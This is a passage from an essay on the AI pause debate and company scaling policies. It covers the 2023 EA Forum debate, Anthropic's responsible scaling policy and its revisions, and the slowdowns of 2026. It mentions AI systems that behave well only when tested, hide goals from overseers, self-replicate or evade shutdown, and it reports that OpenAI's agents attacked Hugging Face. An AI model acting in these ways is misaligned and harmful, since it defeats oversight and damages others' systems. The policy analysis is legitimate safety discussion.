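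The letter from MPs and peers had asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency for an international agreement, but he had more immediate reasons to act. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he cited a letter from the government's own AI Security Institute, which warned that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee them, and a cyberattack that had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before. One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* thought it had taken both to get his attention. ControlAI's campaign may have prepared MPs to press him, but nobody has shown that it changed his mind.

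Burnham did not adopt ControlAI's policy either. His guardrails include neither a pause nor a ban, and companies could keep trying to build superintelligence as long as people stayed in control of it. ControlAI believes nobody could control such a system. If it is right, Burnham's principle that people must stay in control implies a ban, which his government refused to support.

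## The September 2023 debate over whether a pause would help

When Elmore published her case for public campaigning in September 2023, other people who feared AI were arguing that the pause she wanted would do harm. Her essay was one of about a dozen in a debate on the EA Forum, which Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism organised. West announced the debate on 8 September, according to the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, and the first three essays appeared on 16 September, written by David Manheim, a policy researcher; Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy, which was drafting American legislation; and Nora Belrose, an AI researcher. Those who joined over the next nine days included Rob Bensinger of MIRI, the AI researcher Quintin Pope, Matthew Barnett and an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory.

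Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, as Alexander wrote in *Pause For Thought*, his summary of the debate. They differed enormously over how dangerous. In the comments, Belrose put the risk of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1–2%, while Bensinger thought that if smarter-than-human AI came within a few years, everyone would almost certainly die. Elmore's essay has the most points, but Belrose's, which opposed any pause, has the most comments. Most participants published an essay and answered nobody, so much of the argument took place in the comments on Belrose's.

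### Five positions

The participants broadly agreed on what an effective pause would involve. Governments would ban training models above some limit, such as the computing power used for GPT-4. They would also monitor advanced chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that didn't take part. Alexander sorted opinions on whether and when to pause into five positions.

A simple pause would start immediately and last for a fixed time, as in the March letter. Its main benefit would be extra time for alignment research and political preparation. Critics replied that companies needed more than six months to prepare their next large training run anyway, and that everyone would be in the same position afterwards. Bensinger still thought a short voluntary halt was worth having, because it might delay dangerous AI by a few months and would make a longer pause easier for governments to imagine.

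A surgical pause would begin just before AI became dangerous and end just before less careful developers caught up. Alexander wrote that if Western companies were about to build dangerous AI and China was two years behind, the companies should pause for 1.9999 years. A single leading company could do this without anyone's agreement, by using its lead to work on safety.

The anonymous researcher defended a version of this in which fixed tests would trigger the pause. Regulators might, for instance, test whether a system could copy itself and keep running without human help. A developer whose system completed 80% of the subtasks with 80% reliability would have to stop until it could show that the danger wouldn't arise. The researcher gave five reasons for waiting until then to pause. Safety researchers would have better models to study, clearer signs of danger would make governments willing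 to pause for longer, and developers would gain practice in deploying stronger models. The researcher also argued that nearly everyone already agrees that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and that a conditional pause would be easier to put in place because nobody would have to stop anything they were already doing. Several AI companies published promises that followed this pattern.

Everyone might miss the right moment to pause, as Yudkowsky had argued in TIME. In response, the researcher proposed setting the threshold low enough that a developer would almost certainly stop in time. But lowering the threshold makes this proposal more like pausing now.

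Manheim and Larsen preferred a regulatory pause, in which governments hold back the most powerful models until they have an agency that can judge such models. Manheim thought an immediate pause would be impossible to monitor. He wanted every country to pass a law that, from 2025, would ban systems larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed them. No country passed such a law. Larsen wrote that he was "not advocating for a pause right now". He wanted the American government to track advanced chips, license the largest projects and have emergency powers to stop one, so that it could pause AI later if necessary.

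Alexander supported this position by arguing that regulators usually fail by preventing too much. He pointed out that the United States had built almost no nuclear plants under its Nuclear Regulatory Commission, created in 1975, but had also had no major accident. The claim about accidents is true only if the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 doesn't count. A regulator could also be too permissive for a reason peculiar to AI. Even a strict agency might approve an unsafe system that can recognise a test and behave well during it.

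Bensinger wanted a total stop because he thought making superintelligence safe would take decades, which was much the same reason Yudkowsky gave. Elmore also wanted an indefinite halt. Under a total stop, nobody would have to decide which advanced systems are safe, but the stop would have to hold even when better chips and algorithms eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary computers. Alexander guessed that AGI would arrive in about 2040 and that denying everyone computing power could delay it until 2070 at the latest.

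In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) opposed a pause on two independent grounds. She doubted that governments could establish a worldwide pause that achieved its aims, and she thought they would do more harm than good if they succeeded.

Manheim and Bensinger both wanted strong international limits but disagreed sharply about short pauses. Manheim gave an example in which researchers have a 50% chance of making AI safe if they get three years without a pause, but only a 10% chance if a two-year pause is followed by eighteen months of faster progress. Anyone who believes those figures should reject the pause. Bensinger thought researchers had practically no chance in either case, so the six months gained by pausing were better spent trying to get governments to intervene. They differed over how hard alignment is, as did the participants in most of the debate.

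### Compute overhang

Belrose and several others feared that a pause would create a compute overhang. A ban on large training runs doesn't stop manufacturers from improving chips or companies from buying them, so developers can suddenly use far more computing power when the ban ends. Their next models may be much more capable than any that researchers have studied, and mistakes that would have been small in an intermediate model may first appear in a dangerous one.

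The numbers in this table are invented. The largest training run starts at 1 unit of computing power, and the amount available doubles every year. In the last column, a pause reduces demand for chips, so the amount available grows by only 50% a year until the pause ends.

| Year | No pause | Three-year pause, lifted at once | Three-year pause, lifted in steps | Three-year pause, slower chip growth |
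|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 13.5 |

If governments lift the pause all at once, developers go straight from 1 unit to 8 and never study models of 2 or 4 units. One reply is that governments could raise the limit gradually, with safety tests at each step. In the fourth column, the limit doubles every six months from year 3. Developers then build models of every size, but Belrose objected that they would still be moving faster than if nobody had paused.

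She was right about that. In the example, researchers get three years with the smallest models instead of one, but only six months instead of a year at each of the next four sizes. The total is five years either way. Whether this is better depends on whether researchers learn as much from a weak model as from a strong one. A reader of Larsen's essay thought they learned more from strong models, because these resemble the dangerous ones and can help with the research.

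A better reply is that the chips might not pile up. If companies can't train larger models, they have less reason to buy chips, and manufacturers have less reason to build factories. Larsen added that impressive new models attract investment, as GPT-4 had for OpenAI, so fewer of them would mean less money to develop later ones. The last column shows the resulting smaller jump and lasting delay. But chip factories take years to plan, so a short pause would hardly affect supply.

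The size of an overhang depends more on what companies keep spending during a pause than on progress in chip design. Belrose used a real trend in which the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same sum buys 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty, but only about 15% more after six months. Larsen estimated that the computing power available to AI companies was growing fourfold each year, or doubling every six months, mostly because they were spending more.

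By 2026 companies had an obvious use for chips freed by a slowdown. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that companies could earn revenue by running existing models for customers, and that the government could require them to use some of the computing power for safety research. This makes a pause cheaper for the companies, but it also weakens the hope that they would stop buying chips. When the pause ended, they could move the freed chips back to training.

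Developers might also find ways around the ban, which would make the jump smaller but the pause less useful. A commenter on *Is Pausing AI Possible* guessed that even a strictly enforced limit on computing power would slow AI by a factor of only two to four. Developers could still spread training over many smaller sites and improve their algorithms. No government has banned large training runs and then lifted the ban, so any estimate of the jump's size is an extrapolation.

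### Does alignment research need the newest models?

Belrose argued mainly that a pause would limit the trial and error engineers rely on, since they rarely get a complicated system right at the first attempt. It would restrict researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align "pretty well". Researchers would have little left to correct, and methods that worked on GPT-4 might fail on its successors.

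She thought the field had already been through a kind of pause. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and in her view they produced theories that were at best unhelpful and at worst misleading. She cited MIRI, which had admitted that its technical work had failed.

One reader answered that MIRI's failure was to be expected if alignment is very hard, so it was poor evidence that alignment is easy. Daniel Filan, another commenter, defended some of Bostrom's early theory. The comparison is also unfair to a pause at the level of GPT-4, since researchers would still have had GPT-4. Alexander asked a handful of researchers whether they needed a better model, and they said they still had plenty of work to do. He admitted that this was a tiny, informal sample, but Belrose offered no survey.

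Her optimism also rested on what she called the white box argument. A neural network is a computer program with a huge set of adjustable numbers, and its developers can read and change every one. Training repeatedly moves each number in the direction that improves the system's score. Parents have no comparable control over a child's brain, yet most children turn out reasonably well. Belrose argued that if an AI secretly planned to kill people, training would probably remove the plan, because training favours simple solutions and a secret plan doesn't improve the score.

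But people can read a network's numbers without understanding them, and training works against a secret plan only if the plan makes the score worse or the network more complicated. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes suggested that training for good behaviour might instead produce a system that pleases the people who control it while keeping other goals. Such a system would behave like a safe one until it had a chance to act on those goals. The commenters never resolved whether training would produce such a system, and GPT-4's good behaviour couldn't settle the question.

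Belrose later published a revised version, which also appeared on LessWrong. She had originally called Stuart Russell's "assistance games", a well-known research programme, mostly irrelevant to modern AI. In the revision she wrote, more mildly, that researchers were still pursuing it but hadn't made it a significant part of modern systems. She kept her opening claim that the burden of proof lies with people who want a pause, because society doesn't pause most new technologies. A LessWrong reader replied that most new technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe. That is a good answer even on Belrose's own estimate of a 1–2% chance of existential catastrophe, which would be extraordinary for any other product.

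After the debate, Manheim wrote that Belrose had convinced him that the participants differed mainly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and he hoped that evidence would eventually bring the two sides together. The anonymous researcher disagreed, saying that more optimism about alignment wouldn't change their view of a pause, because the question was whether pausing would improve the odds, whatever they were. That is logically right, but the odds still matter, because a pause can reduce a 2% risk by at most 2 percentage points and has drawbacks of its own.

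Some evidence arrived in 2026, when researchers had models much stronger than GPT-4 to study, as Belrose had wanted. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes the researchers as sounding optimistic until news broke that summer that OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and much more pessimistic afterwards. This is one writer's impression, but it suggests that better models had not made alignment as dependable as Belrose expected. It doesn't show that three more years with GPT-4 would have worked better.

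The same writer thought a string of such incidents had made a pause or slowdown "pretty likely". The anonymous researcher had predicted in 2023 that visible danger would increase the will to pause, and so far that looks correct. But the writer, who had at first advocated a pause, became warier of it after talking to a contributor at Anima Labs.

In July 2026 people were still arguing about when to pause. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) reports that some wanted to wait for human-level AI because it would help with safety research and because nothing weaker could cause a catastrophe. Dickens thought a pause would be hard to arrange immediately and harder still at human level. One reason to agree with him is that a system that can do most people's jobs is worth far more than one that can't, so its owners would lose more by stopping. More alarming incidents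 could outweigh this, but relying on them means hoping for accidents that frighten governments without being too severe to survive.

### Would the work move elsewhere?

Belrose thought people were comparing the world as it is with an ideal pause that no real government would adopt. She expected a real pause to cover only some Western countries. The researchers who cared least about safety would move to laboratories abroad or work for them remotely. Illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would rent computers overseas, and governments outside the agreement would invest heavily to get ahead. Law-abiding companies would look for loopholes, for example by building a model with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than GPT-4 but using them more efficiently.

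Manheim called this "a giant straw man". He and Larsen wanted governments to begin with monitoring and national rules and build an international system from there, and neither had proposed a temporary halt in a few countries. Belrose answered that calling a measure a stopgap doesn't guarantee that anything will follow, and asked whether it would still be better than nothing if the international agreement never came. That was a fair question for anyone lobbying a single government. Alexander's partial answer was that countries could negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough others did, so the fear that China would refuse was no reason to avoid talks.

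How quickly the work would move also depends on chips. Larsen noted that Western countries and their allies controlled most of the supply chain for advanced hardware. Suppose a pausing country leads its rival by two years. The rival would catch up in two years at full speed, but would need four if a chip shortage halved its speed. The lead would last longer still if the rival had mostly been copying the leader, because the leader would no longer be producing anything to copy. Alexander thought in 2023 that China had so far only copied American advances.

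Other participants worried less about which country won. Zach Stein-Perlman, who favoured careful timing, didn't think Chinese laboratories would necessarily be less safe than Western ones. He wanted the leading laboratories to be few, friendly and preferably in one country, so that they could coordinate near the end of development. He also feared that the United States would notice China catching up and abandon its pause early, releasing the overhang at the worst moment. Bensinger thought it hardly mattered who built superintelligence first, because nobody knew how to survive it. If he is right, the prospect of development moving abroad is a reason to make the halt worldwide, however careless the new host countries might be.

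A worldwide halt would require rivals to give up something valuable. Gerald Monroe, a persistent critic in the comments, offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody in the previous 150 years had effectively banned a powerful technology with immediate commercial or military uses. Manheim named human cloning and CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, as counterexamples. Both bans succeeded, but manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and neither technology offered a decisive military advantage. After the debate, Manheim conceded that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had thought, though still possible.

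No country has paused, so nobody has been able to observe whether a pause would cause an exodus of researchers or a rush to overtake. A surgical pause would also need an up-to-date estimate of the American lead over China. Comparing the two countries' released models gives only a rough estimate, since companies may not have released their most capable systems.

### Could a pause become permanent?

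Barnett was unsure whether a short pause would do more good than harm, and he worried that it would turn into a long one. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten extra years, with no fixed end date.

He compared earlier moratoriums. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research, and the US government's 2014 halt on funding research that makes viruses more dangerous also ended. But the nuclear powers' 1958 moratorium on tests led to the 1963 treaty against testing above ground, and the bans on human cloning and on editing heritable genes show no sign of ending. Germany shut down some nuclear reactors in 2011 for a planned three months and later gave up nuclear power altogether. Building a reactor remained legal in the United States, but strict rules helped keep nuclear capacity roughly flat from 1990.

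The test ban is a complicated precedent because the voluntary halt that preceded the treaty collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The treaty also allowed underground tests, so the nuclear powers gave up less than Barnett's example suggests.

His best argument was that a pause might be hard to end. If the law required companies to prove that a new system was safe, and the main fear was that a system might hide its intentions, they might not be able to prove it for decades. Meanwhile the overhang would grow, and officials who expected a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ended would have a strong reason to extend it again. Bensinger and Elmore would see repeated extensions as the policy working as intended. They are a bigger problem for people who want a short, well-timed pause, since those people can't control how long voters and ministers keep it in place.

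Barnett thought a pause lasting many decades would probably need a world government with intrusive surveillance. He estimated that a training run of 10^24 operations, perhaps enough for human-level AI one day, already cost about $1 million. The price of computing power halves every two or three years. If an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, this trend would cancel the increase within about a decade. Better algorithms might do so faster. In computer vision, the computing power needed for a given result had been halving roughly every nine months, and at that rate better algorithms would cancel an elevenfold increase in about two and a half years.

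The anonymous researcher replied that governments could also ban improvements in chips and algorithms, and that this would be easier than building a global police state. The reply is reasonable for chips, because few companies can make them, but much weaker for algorithms, which small groups can improve with modest experiments and publish in research papers.

Alexander doubted that stopping AI for decades would require a police state, noting that California had almost managed to ban new houses without becoming one. Barnett replied that a housing ban can tolerate exceptions, but an AI ban fails if somebody can train the system in Switzerland.

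Alexander had another worry about a very long pause. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was a better than 50% chance of extinction or serious decline within a century, especially from engineered diseases. The two figures can't be compared directly, because most pauses would only delay AI. Spread evenly, a 50% risk over a century is about 7% over ten years, so a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI from 20% to below 13%. A smaller cut would be enough if, as Alexander also believed, the other dangers will take generations to become critical. Elmore complained that Alexander took the arrival of AI too much for granted and ignored the possibility that nobody would ever solve alignment.

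Barnett also noticed that demands for strict regulation, almost unheard of in the AI safety community before 2022, had become common. He expected them to grow as AI improved, and they did. British and American legislators have since proposed bans on superintelligence. But no such ban is in force, so it is still unknown whether one would stay in place after it was no longer needed.

### Tyranny and concentrated power

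Belrose thought that if governments managed to enforce a worldwide pause, there was a 30–40% chance it would bring tyranny, which she feared might be permanent. She put the risk from failed alignment at only 1–2%, so she considered a pause the greater danger. Someone who accepted Alexander's 20% estimate of the risk from AI and gave tyranny a 1% chance would reach the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning.

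Manheim complained that Belrose's estimate lumped together a world agency with its own army, which might well be dangerous, and an ordinary treaty with inspections, which would be much less so. He pointed out that the treaty against nuclear proliferation had not produced a global dictatorship. Belrose gave some probability to an ordinary treaty but thought it wouldn't be enough. Alexander called the fear of world dictatorship "silly", because treaties usually fail by being weak. He expected public support for a ban to disappear as soon as the ban interfered with people's laptops. If he is right, people who want a long pause should worry more that it will collapse than that it will lead to tyranny.

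Pope worried about AI concentrating power, with or without a pause. Rulers and companies have always depended on other people, who may refuse orders. AI systems could be more loyal than human subordinates, and anyone with enough money could buy more of them. This would let the powerful convert wealth and authority directly into intelligence. Pope therefore opposed rules that would leave advanced AI to a few supposedly safe companies, and favoured ones that helped small laboratories catch up or restricted uses of AI that centralise power.

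The anonymous researcher was unsure how much concentration Pope feared, and thought the other effects of a pause would probably matter more. The researcher also objected that Pope had assumed people would stay in control, when an AI much more capable than its owner might not be a loyal subordinate.

Pope accepted that regulation could spread power or concentrate it, depending on the details. A limit on the size of new models would hold back the largest companies while smaller ones caught up, whereas a licence that only the largest could afford would protect them from competition. But helping small laboratories catch up also increases the number of developers who could one day build a dangerous system, and Larsen considered the growing number of such developers a key challenge for any government trying to stop them.

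## Company promises to pause under stated conditions

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever it lacked the safeguards for them. Three days earlier, the EA Forum had published the first essays in its debate about a pause. Many people in the AI safety community preferred a conditional pause like Anthropic's, which resembled the "surgical pause" discussed in that debate, to an immediate one.

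Anthropic called its promise a responsible scaling policy. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, was developing the idea with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. According to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), such a policy specifies which capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when continuing without better ones would be too dangerous. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, but saw the policies as a first step that worried companies could take themselves.

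### How one threshold worked

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its Claude 2 model at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but probably can't cause a catastrophe. It defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

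For self-replication, Anthropic listed tasks that a model would have to master to gather resources and survive in the real world. A model with an overall success rate of 50% on these tasks would cross the threshold. Before deciding that a model was below the threshold, Anthropic would try to improve its performance with better tools and further training, at up to 1% of the original training cost, since someone who stole the model could do the same.

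Anthropic would run the tests every three months and whenever a model's effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power, had grown fourfold. The company aimed to make the tests sensitive enough that a model crossing the threshold would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that fell just below the threshold would therefore be tested again before it had grown enough to be dangerous.

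What Anthropic did next would depend on whether its level 3 safeguards were ready:

| What Anthropic finds | What it promised to do |
|--|--|
| The model crosses the threshold and the safeguards exist | Activate them, then continue training |
| The model crosses the threshold and safeguards are missing | Pause training and analyse the risk |
| The analysis shows that the test was too cautious | Write new tests, amend the policy and resume |
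| The analysis confirms that the model is close to level 3 | Stay paused until the safeguards are in place |
| The model has already gone past level 3 | Lock it down at once and consider deleting it |

The safeguards required for training mainly protected against theft, because Anthropic thought a level 3 model was unlikely to survive on its own. They were meant to make theft by criminals unlikely to succeed and to prevent a government from stealing the model "without significant expense". One critic complained that this phrase meant little unless Anthropic named a sum and had an independent team check it.

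Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But it would run the tests and judge the results itself, and its board could amend the policy. It reserved the right to loosen the restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

### The case for waiting

Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft the policy, defended it in *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023). He welcomed the campaigns for a pause because they built public support for regulation, but he thought the campaigners had no coherent policy. He saw good responsible scaling policies as a necessary first step that might not survive without public support.

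Hubinger's criticism of the March letter was reasonable, since the letter set neither a measurable threshold nor a clear test for resuming. His criticism was less fair to Manheim and Larsen, who had just proposed fairly detailed international and American rules.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano said he thought even a preliminary policy like Anthropic's reduced the risk, because it made protective work urgent and made a pause more likely if that work fell behind. He guessed that a very good policy, properly carried out, could bring "perhaps a 10x reduction" in risk. He expected strong signs of dangerous capabilities to appear before a catastrophe, which would give developers a chance to manage the danger or stop.

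A commenter called the tenfold figure "wild", because a lot depends on how hard the underlying problem is. If the total risk were 20%, for example, and half of it came from cases in which nobody finds adequate safeguards in time, even perfect safeguards in the other cases would leave a risk of 10%. To reach the 2% that Christiano's figure implies, pauses would have to prevent four out of five disasters in the hard cases and last until somebody solved the problem. A single company can't achieve that by pausing while its rivals keep training.

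Christiano thought companies were unlikely to universally adopt policies of pausing under stated conditions, and he wanted regulation as well. He believed that a durable, enforced worldwide pause that covered hardware would reduce the risk further, but he thought it would be costly and hard to get, and he didn't want it to be the only option.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, by then married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, also advocated responsible scaling policies. But the pause he described in *We're not ready* was broader than Yudkowsky's in one respect, because it covered important advances in algorithms as well as larger models and new hardware. He thought it plausible that the right length for the pause, or for alternating between pauses and small steps forward, was decades or more.

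### The charge that it legitimised the race

Some campaigners resented hearing such views mainly in private. One group wrote that many people in the AI safety community believed all progress towards AGI should already have stopped, but were much louder in their support for responsible scaling policies. The group called this lying and one of the biggest direct obstacles to its work. Christiano and Karnofsky published their opinions, so the charge doesn't apply to them. It may apply to others, but their private beliefs are hard to check.

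Other critics thought the policies gave companies a respectable reason to keep racing. One accused Anthropic of "safety-washing" because the company could keep building larger models until its own staff and trustees decided that the risk of a catastrophe was too high. Another feared that politicians would think the policies were better than they were, and wanted companies to name the exact tests they would run and what they would do after each result.

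Anthropic had partly done this for level 3 but hadn't written the rules for level 4. It guessed that level 4 might include models that could evade shutdown in the real world or greatly speed up AI research. A participant in the dialogue *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?* therefore called the policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions".

Hubinger told one critic that he didn't think responsible scaling policies were sufficient, and that he didn't oppose pauses or campaigns for them. He thought getting good policies was an effective way to bring about a pause. That is a fair defence of his own position, but it doesn't remove the worry about politicians, who were more likely to hear about a company's promise than about the qualifications its defenders attached to it.

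### Meeting the promise and changing it

In 2023 Anthropic expected the level 3 requirements to become relevant "in the next year or two", and it activated the level 3 safeguards twenty months later, in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with forcing it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, at a cost it found reasonable. The document does not mention a pause in training.

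The policy also influenced other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Later, California, New York and the European Union began to require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, which is a much weaker obligation than a duty to stop.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had been changing the thresholds. In October 2024 it decided that early signs of self-replication would no longer require level 3 safeguards, only more testing. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to show how large a margin should be. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated the level 3 safeguards, it decided that level 3 security didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

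Some of these changes were sensible. Anthropic said it made the last one because someone who wanted help with a weapon was more likely to trick the model into cooperating than to steal it. But if a company can rewrite a threshold as its models approach it, its promise is much weaker than the original policy suggested.

### The end of the unilateral promise

In May 2025, after these revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included its main promise, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic had called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. It dropped the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

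In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The company gave more practical reasons in an accompanying post. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the same tests didn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such trials ended. With such inconclusive evidence, it couldn't easily persuade other companies or governments to act.

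Anthropic also found that American politics had turned against regulation, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had described a security standard strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, and called it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have formally kept the promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but it decided that this would undermine the policy's intent.

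Dropping the promise openly was better than keeping an empty version of it. But Scott Alexander had already made the argument about competitors in 2022, and Anthropic had competitors when it made the promise. In 2023 it had even written that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. The difference in 2026 was that the higher levels were getting close and the governments Anthropic had hoped would help were not helping.

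Anthropic now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near that level has contained the risk, it will wait until it can contain the risk as well as they do. Neither promise applies when a competitor is close to that level and has not contained the risk.

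Instead of the old commitments, Anthropic now publishes safety goals, which it says "are not hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company didn't lower any of its existing safeguards. The new version therefore didn't make existing models less safe, but it removed the rule meant for later, more dangerous ones.

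One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and he asked why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

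Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so whether this was a broken promise depends partly on what the company had led people to believe. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled worrying earlier that Anthropic was breaking an informal promise not to advance AI capabilities. By this account, employees answered on more than a dozen occasions that the responsible scaling policy was the real commitment and bound the company "to a mast". This is only one person's recollection, but it fits Anthropic's public emphasis on the commitment to pause.

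In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations too. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company states that it "would strongly consider" doing so. This doesn't restore the old promise, because any company is free to consider a pause.

### The pauses of 2026

Laboratory employees released the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused part of their training after incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. These pauses followed the damage, whereas a conditional pause is supposed to begin before a model does any.

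In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that the attack on Hugging Face suggested what a more capable system might do.

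He warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is the amount Anthropic had used in 2023 to define a catastrophe. Yet he didn't propose to halt training. He wanted to gain "even an extra year or two" for alignment research in three ways:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check whether it followed its own safety practices.
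- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The companies were therefore more willing to agree to slow down than the two governments whose cooperation they needed, but their only definite commitment was to the evaluators.

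Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why AI companies should police themselves. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader does benefit if everyone slows down together, but that is a reason to put someone else in charge of the slowdown rather than to reject it.

Anthropic acted alone after all on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Amodei announced that the company was delaying training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait longer if its safety work wasn't far enough along by then. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to develop the next ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and that the company had moved staff to safety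 work and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems.

By Amodei's account, neither an incident nor a written threshold triggered this delay. He said Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay is therefore the best evidence so far that a company will slow down before something goes wrong. In February Anthropic had argued that a careful company could make things worse by pausing alone, but this delay is only six weeks long, which may be too short for rivals to gain much.

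Anthropic may nonetheless have been approaching one of its thresholds. Earlier in November, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Under the July policy, the threshold for automated research is met if AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly helps double the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally improved ninefold in a year, for example, they would have to improve eighty-one-fold.

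METR's finding doesn't settle whether Anthropic had reached that point. In July the company specified that progress has to be twice as fast as it was before AI made a large contribution. If AI only keeps progress from slowing, the threshold isn't met, however much work it does. Anthropic, which had already revised the threshold in April, admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

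In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay announcing the delay, Amodei still described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were the benefits of AI, the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. This is also a conditional pause, but outsiders can't check whether the condition has been met because it depends on what the company's leaders believe.

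In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objected that Amodei mostly asserted rather than argued that careful work could make the risks very small. Anthropic hopes to make other companies safer by setting an example at the frontier. Mowshowitz considered its safety standards "woefully inadequate" and replied that by racing towards superintelligence it also encourages other companies to race. This repeats the 2023 charge of legitimising the race, which Anthropic's influence on its rivals makes harder to dismiss, because companies that copy its safety policies may also respond to its speed.

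Amodei also proposed a law that would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023, but the law would apply to every company. It would remove the competitive disadvantage Anthropic had complained of in February, at least among companies subject to the law. However, legislators would have to define the capability thresholds, which Anthropic itself had struggled to do.

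## MIRI's move from alignment research to seeking a halt

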